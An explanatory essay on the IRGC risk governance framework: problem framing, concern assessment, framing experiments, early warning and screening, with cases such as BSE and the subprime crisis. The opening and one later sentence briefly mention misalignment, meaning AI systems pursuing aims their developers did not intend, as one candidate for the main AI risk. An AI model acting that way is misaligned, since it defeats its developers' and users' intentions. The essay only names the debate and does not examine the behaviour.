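# Pre-assessment and concern assessment in the IRGC risk governance framework, and the framing of AI risk

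## The IRGC framework and the place of its first two elements

Risk governance comprises the actors, rules and processes by which people gather, judge, communicate and act on information about risk, including where no single authority decides. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit foundation, published a general framework for it in 2005, developed by a team under the German sociologist Ortwin Renn. Much of the framework resembles familiar risk management, in which experts estimate a harm and officials or managers decide what to do about it, but two of its parts are less familiar. In pre-assessment, before any estimate is made, the people responsible settle what the problem is, how they will watch for signs of it, which route it takes through the process and which scientific conventions apply. Concern assessment is the systematic study of people's perceptions,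 values and worries about a risk, and their likely social responses to it. Under the framework, its findings count as evidence alongside the technical estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.

Pre-assessment and concern assessment both bear on a current disagreement about the main risk from artificial intelligence. Some people think it is misuse, in which users deliberately do harm with AI. Others think it is misalignment, in which systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Still others think it is product harm, in which defective, unsuitable or badly supervised products cause harm in ordinary use.

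### The organisation and its two texts

The idea for the council came out of informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group concluded many risks needed something broader than management or control. The Swiss state secretariat for education and research set up the IRGC in Geneva in 2003 and helped fund it, as did companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re and the electricity supplier Électricité de France. The paper is an insiders' history. Granger Morgan chaired the council's scientific committee, Marie-Valentine Florin later ran the organisation, and Renn is a co-author.

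In 2012, after a government review of the foundation's added value, the IRGC moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, which provided most of its money from then on. According to Morgan and colleagues, the IRGC, which was part academic institute and part think tank and wrote for an international audience, had trouble finding other funders. EPFL says its risk governance centre ceased its activities on 31 July 2023. The foundation has since closed, and its assets have gone to an energy systems laboratory at the Paul Scherrer Institute, another Swiss research body. All of the IRGC's publications are still available on its website.

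Renn wrote the 2005 white paper primarily for the IRGC itself, as he says in *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008), the book reprint of its main text. The council's projects were to cover very different hazards, and comparing them required a shared vocabulary and analytic structure. Some of the risks Renn had in mind cross borders, such as air pollution. Others build up from many countries at once, such as carbon dioxide emissions, or occur in much the same form everywhere, such as car accidents. Often nobody has the authority to make a binding decision about such a risk, so Renn wrote of governance and gave companies, scientists and civil society as much attention as governments. He offered the framework as a default from which users could depart, and expected a revised version for outside risk managers once the IRGC had tested it.

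A revised version for a wider readership came twelve years later, when IRGC (2017) published *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework*. It is a summary of the white paper and keeps the order of the main elements. The wording of the definition of risk is new. Stakeholder engagement and social context now stand next to communication as matters that run through every stage, where the earlier scheme had communication alone. The 2017 text also attaches to the stages lists of the ways in which they commonly fail. That theme goes back to a 2009 report on "governance deficits", which IRGC presented as a continuation of the framework. (Morgan and colleagues date the report to 2019 in their text, but their own table of publications has 2009, which is correct.)

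### Risk and hazard

The white paper defines a risk as an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that humans value. A risk always has two components, the likelihood of the consequence and its severity. The 2017 text shifts the emphasis by defining risk as uncertainty about the consequences together with their severity. The uncertainty may concern what kind of consequence will follow, how likely it is, how bad, where, or when. Under this definition, people can speak of a risk, and begin to govern it, before anyone can put a probability on a defined event. Both versions allow for good outcomes as well as bad ones, though the IRGC concentrates on the bad.

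Because risk is defined in terms of what humans value, two groups with different values can see different risks in the same dam or drug without either being wrong about the facts. A purely technical estimate has to start from somebody's list of valued things.

A hazard is an agent's inherent potential for harm, such as the toxicity of a chemical. Risk is the harm the hazard is likely to do to particular targets, such as people, buildings or ecosystems. A poison is equally hazardous in a sealed drum and in a well, but the risk is far smaller in the drum because people are not exposed to it. Risk also depends on how vulnerable the target is. Renn gives the example of immunisation, which enables the target to resist the hazard without changing the hazard itself.

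### The elements in order

Pre-assessment is the first stage of the process. It consists of problem framing, early warning, screening and the choice of scientific conventions, which together determine what the later stages examine and leave out. Many of the questions that IRGC lists for this stage are non-technical, such as who the stakeholders are, what the power relations between them are, where the boundaries of the evaluation lie in scope and time, and how existing law affects the problem.

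The IRGC's example is the subprime mortgage crisis that began in the United States in 2007. Critics afterwards focused on the banks and on failing regulation. The IRGC argues that a pre-assessment would have framed the risk as systemic, meaning that a whole connected system might break down, and would have included the political pressure to extend home ownership to poorer households and the opacity of the financial products. This argument is made in hindsight, and the example doesn't show that a panel in 2005 would have framed the risk so broadly. It does illustrate the kind of mistake pre-assessment is meant to prevent, which is to assess a problem competently but define it too narrowly.

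Risk appraisal, the second element, combines risk assessment and concern assessment. Risk assessment covers the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability, and, where the data allow, produces a probability distribution over a range of harms. Concern assessment uses psychology, sociology and other social sciences to study what different groups associate with the hazard, its causes and its consequences. The IRGC expects both to use state-of-the-art scientific methods. A concern assessment is therefore research that other researchers can check, and a public meeting or a digest of press coverage would not qualify.

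The IRGC uses the North Sea herring fishery as an example of combining risk assessment with concern assessment. The stock collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored early signs, and the fishery stayed closed until 1981. When warning signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. The IRGC gives much of the credit to combining stock science with an assessment of the concerns of fishermen and the industry. The example is weaker evidence for concern assessment than it appears, because the effect of assessing concerns can't be separated from that of two other factors. By 1995 regulators had also learned from earlier collapses how herring stocks behave, and the people affected took part in the quota decision itself, which is different from having researchers study their concerns.

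Characterisation and evaluation turn the findings into a judgement. Characterisation sorts risks by the state of knowledge about them. Some risks are simple. The case for compulsory seat belts in cars, for example, was straightforward and caused little controversy. The rest are complex, uncertain or ambiguous, and most real risks are a mixture.

Complexity is the difficulty of identifying and quantifying the causes of a particular harm. In a large electricity grid, for example, a failure in one part can cascade through the systems that depend on it, which makes the causes hard to trace.

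Uncertainty is a lack of scientific data, or of clear and good data, and it is reflected in how confident analysts are in their assessment. Uncertainty would be high, for example, if someone released a newly engineered organism into the environment before anyone had fully assessed its effects.

Ambiguity is the existence of several legitimate readings of the same accepted evidence, or of what is tolerable. The standard example is genetically modified crops in Europe. Industry promoted the benefits, while the public feared harm and doubted that the benefits would last. In 2015 a European directive let member states restrict or ban, on their own territory, crops that already had European authorisation. This accommodates a disagreement about values rather than addressing a shortage of data. The case does not fit the definition exactly, because the public also distrusted the evidence that companies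 had produced, so part of the dispute was over what to accept as evidence. The 2017 wording is loose enough to cover this, since it traces ambiguity to divergent perspectives on a risk, including perspectives on its likelihood and severity.

The labels point to different remedies. The IRGC thinks research and expert technical work can normally deal with complexity. When values and interests diverge, further measurement may not help resolve the dispute, and the IRGC recommends involving a wider range of stakeholders.

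Evaluation then places the risk in one of three classes. It is acceptable if no reduction is necessary, tolerable if the benefits justify taking it with measures to reduce it, and intolerable if no such measures would be enough. The IRGC gives nuclear power generation as an example of a tolerable risk. Calling a risk tolerable is a judgement that combines the results of the appraisal with social values, economic interests and politics, and does not mean that everyone tolerates the risk.

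In risk management, managers generate and assess possible responses to the risk, select one, carry it out and monitor the result. They may avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or knowingly accept it.

Three cross-cutting aspects apply throughout the framework. Communication is two-way, both between decision-makers and the public and between decision-makers and the experts who inform them. Stakeholder engagement varies with the kind of risk. Context includes a country's regulatory style and level of economic development, which affect what is feasible there and when.

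### Understanding and deciding

The IRGC's diagram divides the framework into two halves, appraisal for understanding a risk and management for deciding what to do about it. The IRGC wants clearly separate responsibilities for the two, so that assessors can be objective and both sides can be accountable for their own work.

The people responsible for appraisal and those responsible for management share pre-assessment, as they do characterisation and evaluation and the cross-cutting work. The IRGC also wants stakeholder groups to contribute their perspectives. Sharing makes sense because deciding what counts as the problem involves both claims of fact, which managers are badly placed to make alone, and choices about what matters, on which scientists have no special authority. The drawback, which the IRGC does not dwell on, is that managers with an interest in the outcome help set the terms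 on which the assessors will work. Strictly separating the two roles later cannot remove any bias introduced at this stage.

Renn concedes that assessment and management are less cleanly separated in practice than in the diagram. Assessors start with the agent and trace its possible consequences, while managers can intervene anywhere along that chain. With nuclear energy, for example, managers might try to reduce the demand for electricity, replace the reactor with another source, build it somewhere remote or protect the people who live nearby. Some of these options never appear in an assessment of the reactor. Managers also sometimes have to act on insufficient knowledge, and occasionally before any assessment exists.

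### The older sequence, and two limits of the 2005 text

Before the framework, the usual model consisted of assessment, management and communication. Experts estimated the risk, a regulator decided what to do, and someone then explained the decision to the public. Renn (2011), in *Risk Governance*, slides for a European Union workshop in Brussels, marked off these three parts in the IRGC's diagram and remarked that most risk management processes go no further. The framework adds pre-assessment at the start, and characterisation and evaluation between the appraisal and the decision. It also widens the assessment to include the study of concerns.

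The largest change is probably in the public's role. In the older sequence, people outside the process are told of a decision after it is made, and a regulator who learns of their concerns then can do little except defend it. Under the framework, their concerns come in before the decision, first as competing views of what the problem is and then as findings in the appraisal. This takes time and money. The older sequence is often good enough for simple risks, and the IRGC lists indecision as a possible failure that an overly inclusive process can cause.

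The white paper defines risk broadly, but Renn confines the IRGC's efforts to risks with physical consequences for human life, health, and the natural and built environment. Damage to finances, social institutions or psychological well-being counts only when it accompanies physical consequences. Taken literally, this excludes a fraud or loss of privacy that causes no injury or physical damage. A footnote allows for extending the framework to financial, social or political risks in their own right, and by 2017 the IRGC was using the subprime crisis as its model case for pre-assessment, so the restriction had loosened in practice. But the categories in the 2005 text are based largely on physical agents, from radiation and toxic substances to floods, and anyone who applies them to other kinds of harm is relying on the footnote.

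The other limit is that the steps of pre-assessment need not happen first. Their priority is logical, since nobody can measure a risk without some idea of what it is. A warning may arrive before anyone has framed the problem, and a new group of stakeholders may dispute what a regulator's rules are about when those rules are already in force.

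## Problem framing: deciding what counts as the risk

Pre-assessment includes problem framing, which means selecting and interpreting some phenomena, and not others, as the risk to be dealt with. IRGC (2008) made framing part of its definition of risk governance, along with identification, assessment, management and communication. Renn treated framing as much more than a formal statement of scope because of his view of what a risk is.

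### Risk as a mental construct

Renn writes in the white paper that risks are mental constructions and not real phenomena, a phrase he takes from a 2003 OECD report. He means this fairly narrowly. People can observe a flood, but the risk of a flood is their picture of something that has not happened and may never happen. They put this picture together from signals such as rainfall records and the height of the river bank, and cannot count risks directly as they could count trees or houses.

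Risk is a mental construct, but it is based on experience of actual harm, such as deaths, illness and collapsed buildings. It also depends on the belief that people can prevent harm by acting in advance. Someone who regards a flood as an act of God has little use for the concept of flood risk, and someone else may see the same flood as an opportunity. Renn thinks some constructs are better than others, depending on how accurate their predictions are. He admits that accuracy is hard to check, since in theory one would have to wait indefinitely to confirm a probability.

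Researchers on risk have long argued over whether their evidence depicts the world as it is (realism) or reflects the ideas and conventions of the people who produce it (constructivism). Renn's main text leans towards constructivism, but in a footnote he declines to take a side, because anyone who handles a risk has to make claims both about causes and effects and about what is good, acceptable or tolerable. He distinguishes predicting what will follow from an option from judging whether it is desirable, since people justify the two kinds of claim in different ways, though he grants that evidence is never free of values and that values always rest on some assumptions about the facts. In his 2011 slides, Renn wrote that a concept of risk should both include social constructions and avoid a relativist view of knowledge.

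Separating evidence from values works for most purposes. A realist and a constructivist can both ask how many people a chemical is likely to harm, and then ask separately whether that number is tolerable. The separation works less well when people disagree about what to accept as evidence, as they did over company data on genetically modified crops. The line between evidence and values is then part of the dispute, and a framework that takes that line as given can't settle where to draw it.

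### The selection rule and its two conditions

In theory, people can connect almost any substance, activity or event with an infinite number of bad outcomes. They cannot worry about all of them, so societies choose which to consider. Renn does not think the choice is arbitrary. Cultural values guide it, such as the shared belief that every individual life is worth protecting. Resources also matter, since a government has to decide whether to pay for early warning of a very unlikely but terrible disaster. People also reason systematically about what to consider, for example by using probability theory to separate more likely events from less likely ones.

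No single body makes this selection. Government agencies take part, as do the companies that create a risk, the people it affects, and bystanders such as the media, and they are often in conflict. Whether they reach a consensus on what deserves attention depends, for Renn, on the legitimacy of the selection rule, which is the rule that says which possible harms will be considered. He gives two conditions for people to accept such a rule:

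- They agree on the underlying goal. The law often prescribes one, such as preventing damage to health.
- They agree on what present knowledge implies for that goal, meaning whether the hazard in question affects it, and how much.

People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether there is a risk to deal with, because they have different goals. Renn's mention of purity laws for drinking water illustrates this. Suppose chemists find a trace of an industrial compound in a reservoir, and everyone accepts that it is too dilute to make anybody ill. The selection rule would exclude the compound if the goal is to protect health, but include it if the goal is to keep the water undisturbed.

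The second condition can also fail on its own. Two toxicologists may both want only to protect health but disagree about whether the same animal studies show a danger to people at low doses. More research might resolve their disagreement, unlike the one over the reservoir.

The conditions are demanding as written, because all actors must agree on both points, and few of the risks that reach a body like the IRGC would meet them. Renn offers no fallback rule for deciding what to consider when actors disagree. It seems best to read the conditions as a way to locate a disagreement, since people who know which condition has failed at least know what kind of argument they are having.

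### Three views of risk in food

Renn illustrates framing with food. Consumers may feel that all artificial additives pose a risk. The food industry may worry more about pathogens, which become dangerous when people don't know how to store and prepare food. Environmental groups may be concerned about industrial food compared with organic food. These positions are stylised, not survey findings. Renn does not sort them into disputes about values and disputes about evidence, but doing so shows how the two conditions work in practice.

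Consumers and the industry may well share the goal that food should not make people ill. If so, they disagree about causes, and toxicology and records of food poisoning are directly relevant. Evidence could in principle show that a given additive has no effect at the doses people eat, or that badly stored chicken puts far more people in hospital than the additive does.

But some of those consumers may want food without artificial substances for its own sake, and a study showing that an additive is harmless doesn't address that goal. One can tell the two kinds of consumer apart by asking what result would change their mind. The dispute is over evidence if a clean toxicity study would end the worry, and at least partly about values if it wouldn't.

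The environmental groups are harder to classify, because the contrast between industrial and organic food covers several possible harms. If they mean pesticide residues in food, they share the health goal and disagree with the industry about the facts. If they mean damage to soil and wildlife, they have added a goal that the other two groups may not share or may rank lower.

Each frame also implies who should act, since manufacturers control additives and customers control how food is stored at home. Manufacturers would benefit if people accepted that the main risk in food comes from how customers handle it at home. That claim could still be true, since poor storage does make people ill, but others have a reason to check it.

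Renn warns in particular against confusing questions of values with questions of evidence. A company does this if it responds to a customer who wants natural food with another safety study. A campaigner does it by presenting an objection to industrial farming as a claim about toxicity, because regulators listen to health claims. The discussion then turns to data that neither side really cares about. Disagreements over whether AI risk is mainly misuse, misalignment or product harm mix values and evidence in a similar way.

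### Indicators and questions

Renn ends his account of pre-assessment with a table that gives three indicators of how a risk was framed. The first is whether people agree on the goals of the selection rule. The second is whether they agree on the relevance of the evidence. This differs slightly from his second condition, since two people can accept that animal studies are relevant and still draw different conclusions from them. The third is the choice of frame, which can be risk, opportunity or fate.

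The third indicator has large practical effects. People who treat an event as fate see nothing to govern and at most prepare to endure it. If officials see a new technology mainly as an opportunity, they are likely to hand it to the part of government that promotes industry, and questions about harm come up late. Renn offers the indicators as rough aids and says the list is incomplete. He sets no threshold at which dissent becomes serious, so two analysts could record the same dispute differently.

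In 2017 IRGC replaced the indicators with a list of questions for the people doing the pre-assessment. The questions cover stakeholders, power relations, boundaries and existing law, as well as which opportunities are at stake along with the risks, how stakeholders' views affect the definition of the problem, and whether the risk mobilises different groups.

The remaining questions cover signs of trouble, methods of assessment and the capability of the organisations involved. The main change from 2005 is the attention to people and power. Renn's indicators cover whether the participants agree, whereas the later questions also cover who the participants are and which of them can make their view prevail. This matters because consensus means little if the people who would have objected did not take part.

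The choice of boundaries can decide an assessment's result, even though it looks like an administrative question. An assessment of a dam that covers ten years and the valley below may find little wrong. One that covers a century and includes the fisheries at the river's mouth may reach a quite different conclusion from the same engineering data. IRGC lists a wrongly drawn scope among the common failures of pre-assessment, for instance when people take a risk to be local and it is much broader, or the reverse. It also lists conflicting stakeholder views as a failure of framing, which is strange, because one purpose of the exercise is to find those conflicts, and the failure would be to miss them.

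### Could anyone have framed the subprime crisis more widely?

IRGC bases its case for wide framing on its claim that a pre-assessment before the subprime crisis "would have framed financial risks as systemic". Even if that frame looks right now, people might not have been able to choose it in, say, 2005.

An analyst in 2005 could have identified parts of the frame. Political pressure to extend home ownership was well known, and an investor who tried and failed to understand a financial product would have learned that it was opaque. The idea of systemic risk was also available, since the OECD had used the term in 2003 and Renn's white paper made such risks a main concern of the IRGC. But Renn applied the term to risks to health and the environment and their wider social and financial effects. An analyst who followed the white paper strictly would have needed its footnote on financial risks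 to consider mortgages at all.

An analyst in 2005 who had all the parts would still have had to pick them out from a long list of features of the American economy that might one day cause trouble. The 2017 example lists only the ones that did. The others have been forgotten, so the right selection looks easier than it was.

The two conditions for accepting a selection rule may also have been hard to meet. A politician who wanted poorer families to own homes could reasonably see the new loans as an opportunity, while a banking supervisor concerned with stability might see them as a hazard. They would have disagreed about the goal, or at least about which goal came first. Even if everyone had put stability first, they would still have had to agree that defaults in one part of the mortgage market could bring down institutions far from it. A broad frame needed support on both points while the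 loans were making money for lenders and putting families into houses.

In its account of the case, IRGC mentions no warning from before 2007 and no group that had already proposed the wider framing but was not listened to. Its herring example is stronger in this respect because regulators had signs of low stocks and ignored them.

IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), which includes the subprime crisis among its case studies, is more guarded about what foresight can achieve. The common failures it describes include missing a fast or fundamental change in a system and failing to imagine events outside the expected pattern. On the second failure, IRGC concedes that following a checklist is not enough to understand a risk. That is hard to reconcile with the confident 2017 claim about what pre-assessment "would have" done. A pre-assessment could have produced the wider frame and given someone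 a reason to ask about the links between housing policy, lending and the rest of the financial system, but it might equally have produced a narrower report on fraud by mortgage brokers.

A fair test would require panels to write down their frames before anyone knew the outcome. Someone would later count the wide frames that came to nothing along with those that proved right. Every extra factor in a wide frame needs data and somebody's time, and a record of only the successes would leave out the effort spent on the frames that came to nothing.

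### Experiments on framing

The best-known psychological study Renn cites when he defines framing is *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Programme A, the sure option.

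A second group of 155 read the same story with different wording. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the sure option. Yet A and C are the same programme, since 200 of the 600 survive in both, and B and D are the same gamble. The gamble also leaves 200 survivors on average (one third of 600), so neither option is expected to save more lives.

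Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. The wording sets the reference point, which is everyone dying when outcomes are described as people "saved" and everyone living when they are described as people who "die". Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 600 lives likewise feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds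 chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain.

The finding has held up well, though the original effect was unusually large. *Online panels in social science research* reports a replication on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and on another online panel. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives pooled figures from an earlier meta-analysis of more than 40 studies.

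| Study | Chose the sure option, "saved" wording | Chose the sure option, "die" wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| *Online panels in social science research*, Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 |
| *Online panels in social science research*, Prime Panels (participants who passed a screening test) | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 |
| Pooled similar studies, in Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22 |

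About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this did not change the size of the effect. Kühberger also describes a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and a large replication project that included every participating laboratory's results, regardless of outcome. Both found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is moderate by the standards of psychology. When DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the numbers and the layout, the gap still averaged about 26 points.

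Other results from the 1981 paper have replicated less well. Tversky and Kahneman found that 88% of people who had lost a $10 bill on the way to the theatre would still buy a $10 ticket, but only 46% of those who had lost the ticket itself would buy another. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a registered replication, found a real but much smaller difference, 90% against 77%. In the original study, 68% of respondents would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so for a $125 one. In the replication, only 11% would make the trip in one case and 7% in the other, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Part of the reason may be that $5 buys much less than it did in 1981.

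These experiments bear on risk governance less directly than Renn's citation suggests. Kühberger follows the political scientist James Druckman in separating two kinds of framing. In equivalency framing, people describe the same facts in different words, as in the disease problem. In emphasis framing, they emphasise different considerations, for instance by presenting government help for the poor either as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Framing in the IRGC's sense is mostly emphasis framing. A regulator who looks at additives and one who looks at kitchen hygiene are considering different harms, and can rationally judge them differently. The replicated figures show that judgement can shift even when nothing is left out, but they don't measure the effect of omitting considerations.

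Two other results in the 1981 paper are more relevant to problem framing, because they concern where people draw the boundary of a problem. In one, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better pair. People who considered each decision separately ended up with a worse result than people who saw the options combined, and the pattern remained when people played for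 real money.

Tversky and Kahneman describe the other result, which comes from an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. It concerned a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when told it worked completely against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told it worked in half of all cases, although the protection was the same. Partial protection looks complete when the risk is defined as a single strain. For the same reason, a safety measure that entirely removes one narrowly framed risk could look better than it should.

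These findings apply only partly to a framing panel. The participants were individuals answering brief questions about options that someone else had written, while a panel has months, data and colleagues who disagree. The effect of gain and loss wording also depends on the setting. Kühberger reports that its effect on the persuasiveness of messages is very small, at about 0.1 standard deviations in earlier meta-analyses.

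### Who sets the frame

If framing matters this much, whoever convenes the process has a lot of influence over the outcome. The foreword to the European Commission's *Goverscience seminar on inclusive risk governance* (2009) opens with "defining risk is an expression of power". The convener chooses the subject named in the invitation. A meeting on food additives would attract different people from a meeting on home hygiene, and they would ask for different data. Tversky and Kahneman note that people are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how those frames might change their preferences, so an agency can narrow a problem in good faith.

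The framework's main answer is to involve stakeholder groups during pre-assessment, before anyone has defined the question. In 2009, IRGC counted failure to consult the relevant stakeholders as a separate deficit. It argued that consultation gives assessors better information and makes their work more legitimate, provided that participants' interests and biases are carefully managed.

One experiment gives modest support to the idea that people who see rival frames together depend less on the one they happened to see first. In a version of the disease problem that Kühberger describes, Druckman told people both that 200 would be saved and that 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. It isn't clear whether this happened because people saw both wordings or because they saw both numbers. Hearing each other out also will not remove a disagreement about goals.

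Including stakeholders early does not fully solve the problem, because somebody still decides who counts as relevant. Organised groups are easy to find and invite, but people who do not yet know that a risk will affect them are harder to reach. In the mortgage case, they would have included a large part of the public in several countries. IRGC warns about the exclusion of stakeholders and the hidden agendas of experts, but it places both warnings under evaluation, a later stage. They are also a weak check on the convener, because they rely on the convener to act on them.

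Openness about the selection rule may be a better safeguard. Renn lists the rule among the prior judgements that risk managers and interested parties should know about and understand. If an agency publishes which harms it has decided to consider, and why, people it did not invite can still object.

The framework also allows for revision, because the steps of pre-assessment have no fixed order and a new warning can reopen the question of what the problem is. This is an advantage over a process in which the scope is final, but revision gets harder with time. After a few years, an agency has a mandate, a budget and data that it collected under the first frame. Evidence for a rival frame may not exist, because nobody had a reason to gather it.

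## Early warning and screening: finding risks and choosing their route

Early warning is the part of pre-assessment meant to catch hazards that an agency's existing frame leaves out. In the white paper, Renn describes it as a systematic search for new hazards and gives three indicators: unusual events, gaps between modelled and observed phenomena, and novel activities. Screening, the next step, is a first sorting of risks into assessment and management routes.

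### What the searchers look for

An unusual event may be a cluster of illnesses that matches no known disease. In 1986, for example, British cattle began to fall ill with what turned out to be bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a brain disease that people can catch from infected beef. IRGC says in its 2009 report on governance deficits that BSE gave no obvious early warning, because the animals were sick but nobody could find a clear cause. Farmers and vets also could not tell whether the disease threatened people.

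A gap between what models predict and what is observed is a more precise sign, because it shows which belief is wrong. In 1985, for example, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen much further than atmospheric models predicted. The gap was less formal in the later BSE case. Expert groups had concluded that the disease was unlikely to affect human health, but evidence then grew that it could pass to other species, including cats and pigs. The authorities then had a reason to reopen the question, but they kept assuring the public that British beef was safe. This indicator only works if somebody has a model and measures what it predicts.

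Looking for novel activities requires no sign of harm. A new industrial material counts because nobody has experience of it. Novelty is therefore the only one of the three indicators that can give a warning before anything has gone wrong, but it probably also produces the most false alarms, since most new activities never cause a disaster.

### Watching and acting

According to Renn, early warning suffers when institutions make too little effort to collect and interpret signs of risk, and when the people who look for these signs communicate poorly with the people who could act on them. His example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people. He saw a gap between the early warning that was possible and the decision to install or use it.

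Before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, countries around the Pacific had run a shared tsunami warning system for decades, but the Indian Ocean had none and few instruments that could detect an approaching wave. Scientists in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes but had no established way to alert the coasts in danger. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, so a warning could have given many people there time to move inland. It could have done much less in northern Sumatra, where most of the victims died and the first waves arrived within about half an hour. People there would have needed to know to leave the shore as soon as they felt a strong earthquake.

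The tsunami is a slightly odd example of a search for new hazards, because scientists already understood tsunamis well. BSE is a better example, and it shows the same breakdown in communication. Britain's Department of Health was responsible for public health, and its agriculture ministry was responsible for animal health and farming interests. According to IRGC, communication and collaboration between them were slow or non-existent. By 2001 the disease had cost the government an estimated £4.4 billion, and by September 2009 its human form had killed 165 people.

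IRGC lists failing to detect a warning and failing to respond to one adequately as separate deficits. An inadequate response can be too weak, which leads to loss of life and property, or too strong, which wastes resources and can lead regulators to stifle a useful technology.

### Why most alarms can be false

Over-reaction is a serious problem even for a good detector. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 signals in a year, and 10 of them come from real hazards. Its detector catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

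| | Real hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are real. The detector correctly classifies 90% of the signals in each column, but harmless signals outnumber real ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the harmless signals produces more false alarms than true ones.

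This affects how much the agency can afford to spend on each alarm. If it responds to all 108, it prevents at most nine harms, so it pays for at least 12 responses for each harm it prevents. A response that costs £1 million is therefore worth it only if a real hazard would do more than £12 million of preventable damage. If every real hazard cost as much as BSE, spending more than £360 million on each alarm would still be worth it. But most hazards do much less damage than that, and the agency does not know in advance which alarms concern the most damaging ones.

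Making the detector more sensitive barely raises the share of alarms that are true. If it caught all 10 real hazards, the share would rise only to about 9%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless signals, the share would rise to about 48%. The agency could also give every flagged signal a second check of the same accuracy. That would leave about eight real hazards and ten false alarms, a share of 45%, but would miss about one more real hazard. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is unlikely if both use the same data.

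It makes sense, then, for the agency to start with a cheap response, such as collecting more data, and to save expensive measures for alarms that still look real after further investigation. The exception is a hazard that could do irreversible damage in the meantime. Real agencies can't fill in the table, because nobody knows what proportion of signals about new technologies are real. One reason is that some harms take decades to appear, so an alarm that looks false after five years may prove true after thirty.

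### Screening

Screening provides the quick second look, but its main purpose is to match the effort of an assessment to the risk. Renn suggests criteria such as hazard potential (how much harm the agent could do), persistence (how long it lasts) and ubiquity (how widely it spreads). An agency can often estimate persistence and ubiquity before it knows what harm, if any, a substance does. These two criteria matter because nobody can take back a long-lived substance once it has spread around the world. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, were barely toxic to people, so a screen for toxicity alone would have let them through.

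The simplest choices of route depend on how familiar, serious and urgent the risk is. A known risk goes through an established procedure, often at an agency that already handles similar risks. When a risk seems minor, Renn allows managers to cut short the risk assessment or the concern assessment. In an impending crisis, they may have to act before any assessment. For instance, a food agency that traces an outbreak of poisoning to one factory can recall the product first and identify the contaminant later. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, calls the rules for such choices risk assessment policy.

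Both shortcuts can go wrong. European regulators once waived detailed toxicological studies of genetically modified foods that seemed similar to conventional ones, under a principle known as substantial equivalence. This treated a screening result as if it were a full assessment. Ely (2008), in *Safety is just the start if we want good regulation*, reports that regulators later made the comparison only the first step of a more rigorous assessment. In an emergency, officials may be tempted to delay. After British officials decided to ban cattle feed made from animal carcasses, concern for the industry's finances delayed the ban by five weeks.

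### A fuller set of routes

Shortly before the white paper, Renn helped to design a more detailed screen for European regulators. Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold (2004), in *The precautionary principle*, proposed asking four questions about each threat, roughly in this order:

- Is it definitely serious? If so, regulators presume that they should prevent it, and look only for reasons not to, such as an overriding social need.
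- Is it scientifically uncertain? Signs include an unprecedented product or a lack of applicable models and data. Regulators then use precautionary appraisal, which does not rely on probabilities, puts the burden of persuasion on the proponents and compares a wide range of alternatives.
- Is it complex or large in scale? External specialists then carry out an extended risk assessment with more sophisticated models.
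- Is it socially and politically ambiguous? A discursive process follows, in which stakeholders and affected citizens deliberate about it.

A threat that meets none of these conditions gets a standard risk assessment by the agency's own staff, with a presumption in favour of approval. Renn and colleagues expected a very large number of routine risks to take this route. A threat can also take several routes at once, so a product that is both uncertain and disputed would be treated for both uncertainty and dispute.

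They tested screening on organic chemicals, using two filters for global environmental threats. One, named after Pandora's box, combines how long a molecule lasts with how far it travels before it breaks down. The other screens for bioaccumulation, the build-up of a substance in living things, and combines a molecule's lifetime with its tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water. They grade each property as low, medium or high.

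| Filter | Property | Low/medium limit | Medium/high limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | Distance travelled | 340 km | 8,600 km |
| Pandora | Half-life | 9 days | 50 days |
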